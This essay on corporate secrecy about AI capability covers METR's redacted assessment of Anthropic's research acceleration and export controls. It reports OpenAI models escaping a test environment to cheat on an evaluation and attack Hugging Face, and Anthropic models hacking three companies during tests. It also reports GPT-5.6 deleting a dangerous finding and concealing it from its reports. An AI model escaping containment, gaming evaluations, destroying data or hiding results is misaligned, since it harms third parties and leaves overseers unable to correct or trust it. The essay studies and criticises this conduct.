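The case against withholding is stronger for a company than for a small theoretical institute, because a company's secret may be a powerful system that it is already using. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Charlotte Stix, who works on AI governance, argue that AI companies' internal, often private, development is a serious threat to society.

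Events in 2026 supported their concern. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warns that companies run models internally before much safety testing and without some of the safeguards on public versions. A company's published safety tests may therefore not reflect how its own staff use a model. In July, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's models, running without the usual monitoring, also hacked three companies during separate tests.

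In these cases, people outside the laboratories were at risk from systems they did not know about. Keeping the training methods secret might have slowed rivals, but it would not have protected Hugging Face. Outsiders could have benefited from knowing what the models could do and which safeguards were off, and that information would not have helped anyone train a better model.

### METR's redacted assessment

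In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, an evaluation organisation, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

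METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help.

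METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

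| Question | What METR could publish | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are benchmark scores rising? | An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with results from other ways of analysing the data | The reasoning and the scores of released models, but not those of internal models |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | A guess of about 80% | Very little, because the answer depends on internal data and interviews |
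| Will a bottleneck stop the acceleration? | The conclusion that METR had found none | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

The benchmark estimate comes from an index that combines scores from many tests. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outsiders can dispute these choices but cannot test Anthropic's internal models, which matter a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a sceptic looking only at released models could still see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

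Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about the rest. They have some reason to, since METR had no financial stake in the answer and was open about its uncertainty. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader is especially important for such evidence, because they might interpret it differently.

Outside access had already revealed one difference between what Anthropic published and what it believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup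 could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for accelerated progress.

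METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and wording of a survey of how staff used AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Anyone could criticise the survey's design from the published description, but noticing what the public version of the August report left out required access to the private version.

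### Caution or commerce

In late November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December. White described the redacted information as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

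The two reasons are hard to separate, because a training method that is valuable to Anthropic can also be dangerous in a rival's hands. The safety reason can still be sincere. A company interested only in secrecy could have refused METR access, and full publication might well have helped less careful developers. But safety cannot justify every omission. Anthropic privately admitted that the acceleration might exceed two. Publishing that admission would have taught rivals little about how to train a model, and legislators could have used it.

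The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. Byrne accepted that Anthropic might have grounds for keeping sensitive material from the public, but asked it to give the committee a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

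Byrne is asking for controlled access, which tests Anthropic's motives better than a demand for publication would. A few legislators and technical advisers could read the report without sending it to other developers. Any controlled access carries a risk of leaks, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for restrictions on copying and for a separate summary of the training details. Anthropic would find it harder to justify refusing every outside body except the one it had chosen.

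### What governments try to control

Governments also have to decide which knowledge about AI is still worth guarding. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. It covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

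The exemption suggests that Chinese officials regard publication as irreversible. Requiring a licence to export a paper that foreigners have already downloaded would burden Chinese companies without protecting anything. American export rules also exclude published technology. The exception for online access follows the same reasoning, because the provider still holds the model and can cut users off.

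China also has a commercial reason for the exemption, since its developers have won many foreign users by releasing open models, and the draft offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is therefore only modest evidence of what officials consider dangerous. Such an exemption can also reward developers for publishing before the controls begin, even though nobody can undo publication.

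### When an AI makes the discovery

Withholding a method works only until someone else discovers it, and AI models are increasingly making such discoveries. *METR*, a summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a machine-learning task with no published solution. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to devise, implement and test these insights.

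The insights were modest, and somebody had already chosen a problem with a known solution. Mythos Preview also judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident. Other agents have had similar trouble. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did all the engineering for two research papers without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. A clever solution to a clear problem is therefore harder to keep secret than an insight that depends on asking an unusual question.

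How long a secret lasts also depends on how hard it is to check a guess. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that as hypotheses become almost effortless to generate, the scarce resource will be the money, materials and laboratory time needed to test them. AI can already predict millions of crystal structures, but someone still has to make the materials to test those predictions. A computer can check a proof or a software flaw, so AI models will probably rediscover those kinds of secrets first. Capability research falls in between, because a model can test a training idea on a small scale without a laboratory, but developers may need a huge amount of computing power to learn whether it works on a large scale.

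AI discovery also changes who has to decide what to do. The teams behind the bird flu papers and the Paraphrase Project were experts who could recognise a hazard and knew whom to call. Somebody who asks a model to work on a number theory problem might receive a way to break encryption without recognising it. That person may have no biosafety committee or security department to ask, and the model might be the first to detect the danger.

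### An experiment with dangerous findings

In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what models do in that position. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that such reports often leaked to the military.

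Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three ordinary ones from the same field, which was mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers used eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use. They never mentioned weapons or misuse or told the model that a finding was dangerous. In one case, they told it only that it had proved a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

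GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes it deleted the result and did not report the finding. In one such episode it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read some routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. The other models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted anything and always disclosed the deletion when they did.

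GPT-5.6 was also inconsistent. In another report on factoring, it explained the threat to encryption and recommended giving the result the highest priority. This inconsistency matters because several agents may make the same discovery. If ten agents made it independently and each had a 93% chance of omitting it from its report, the chance that all ten would omit it is 0.93^10, or about 48%. Even a model that usually omits such discoveries might therefore reveal them, and the organisation would meanwhile have lost some of the warnings it needed.

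The scenario was artificial in ways that probably encouraged concealment. A real agent could often ask its user what to do or send the result through a more secure channel, but here the only message available was a report that could leak. The model was also told that no human could repeat the discovery, which made deletion look more effective than it would be when other models might find the same thing. And a model may behave differently if it suspects the finding is invented. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 would hide a real discovery, but they show that it sometimes decides to hide a finding without being asked, and that the models differ a great deal.

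### Should an AI decide unasked?

The experiment's title refers to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and was troubled by it for the rest of his life. People might admire a physicist who had burned the plans instead. An AI agent could be in a similar position if it alone understood a discovery and had good evidence that its operators meant to use it for mass murder. A rule requiring the agent to report everything to everyone would then be dangerous.

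But GPT-5.6 had only the information that reports often leaked. It could not tell whether defenders already had the result or urgently needed it, and nobody was there to correct its mistakes. A proof that breaks encryption also gives people a reason to replace that encryption. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had quietly deleted their findings about weaknesses in current cryptography, governments would not have known that they needed to replace it quickly.

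Deletion also gives up the main advantage of withholding, which is that somebody can change the decision later. Szilard, whom Kezin and colleagues contrast with Oppenheimer, kept his chain-reaction patent secret but did not destroy it, so the British Admiralty could still decide what to do with it.

An agent that hides a proof because it distrusts its operators could hide a failed safety test or its own mistakes for the same reason. Copies of one model may also share an error of judgement about what to hide, which could affect thousands of laboratories at once. People could not easily detect the error because the evidence would be missing.

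A better rule would let the agent withhold details from an insecure report but require it to say that it has done so. It could write that it has found something potentially dangerous, keep the files intact and ask for a secure way to explain. Navaie proposes much the same for human researchers. Before the agent starts work, the organisation running it would have to set up the secure channel and decide who reads it. This would not help if the operators were malicious, but an agent can stop working for them without destroying anything or lying about what it found.

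### How far the comparison with viruses and software flaws goes

Some of the reasoning about pathogens and software flaws also applies to AI capability. Publication is just as permanent, and withholding achieves little if others are about to make the same discovery. Scarce resources limit who can use published knowledge, since many developers could understand a new training method but not afford to use it on a large model. Governments can therefore limit the use of a public method by restricting access to advanced chips, much as they control uranium although the physics of fission is in textbooks. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper and better methods need less computing power.

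The comparison with software is also poor because PHP's maintainers could publish once they had a patch, but no patch removes the danger of knowing how to build more capable AI. A developer might wait until researchers have better ways to control powerful models, but nobody has agreed how good those methods would have to be. Without an agreed standard, a company can call its secrecy temporary and continue it indefinitely.

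Attackers and defenders are also hard to identify. A recipe for a more transmissible virus mainly helps people who want to cause harm, or the few scientists preparing for an outbreak. A better training method might help a hospital, a criminal and the team that maintains PHP, all through the same model. Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders still makes sense, but the answer depends on all the ways people later use the model.

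Above all, AI companies use the knowledge they withhold. The bird flu board wanted to limit who could make the virus, and nobody expected the laboratories that already had it to profit from making more. When an AI company withholds a training method from its rivals, it continues to build more capable models with that method. If the danger comes from such models existing at all, secrecy reduces the number of developers who can build them but does not remove the danger.

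A company that withholds a method because faster progress is dangerous should therefore be willing to limit its own pace. White told the committee that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier" and had proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. White also said that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps in that direction. Outsiders could judge those steps only if they could see how fast the company's research was going, and Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.
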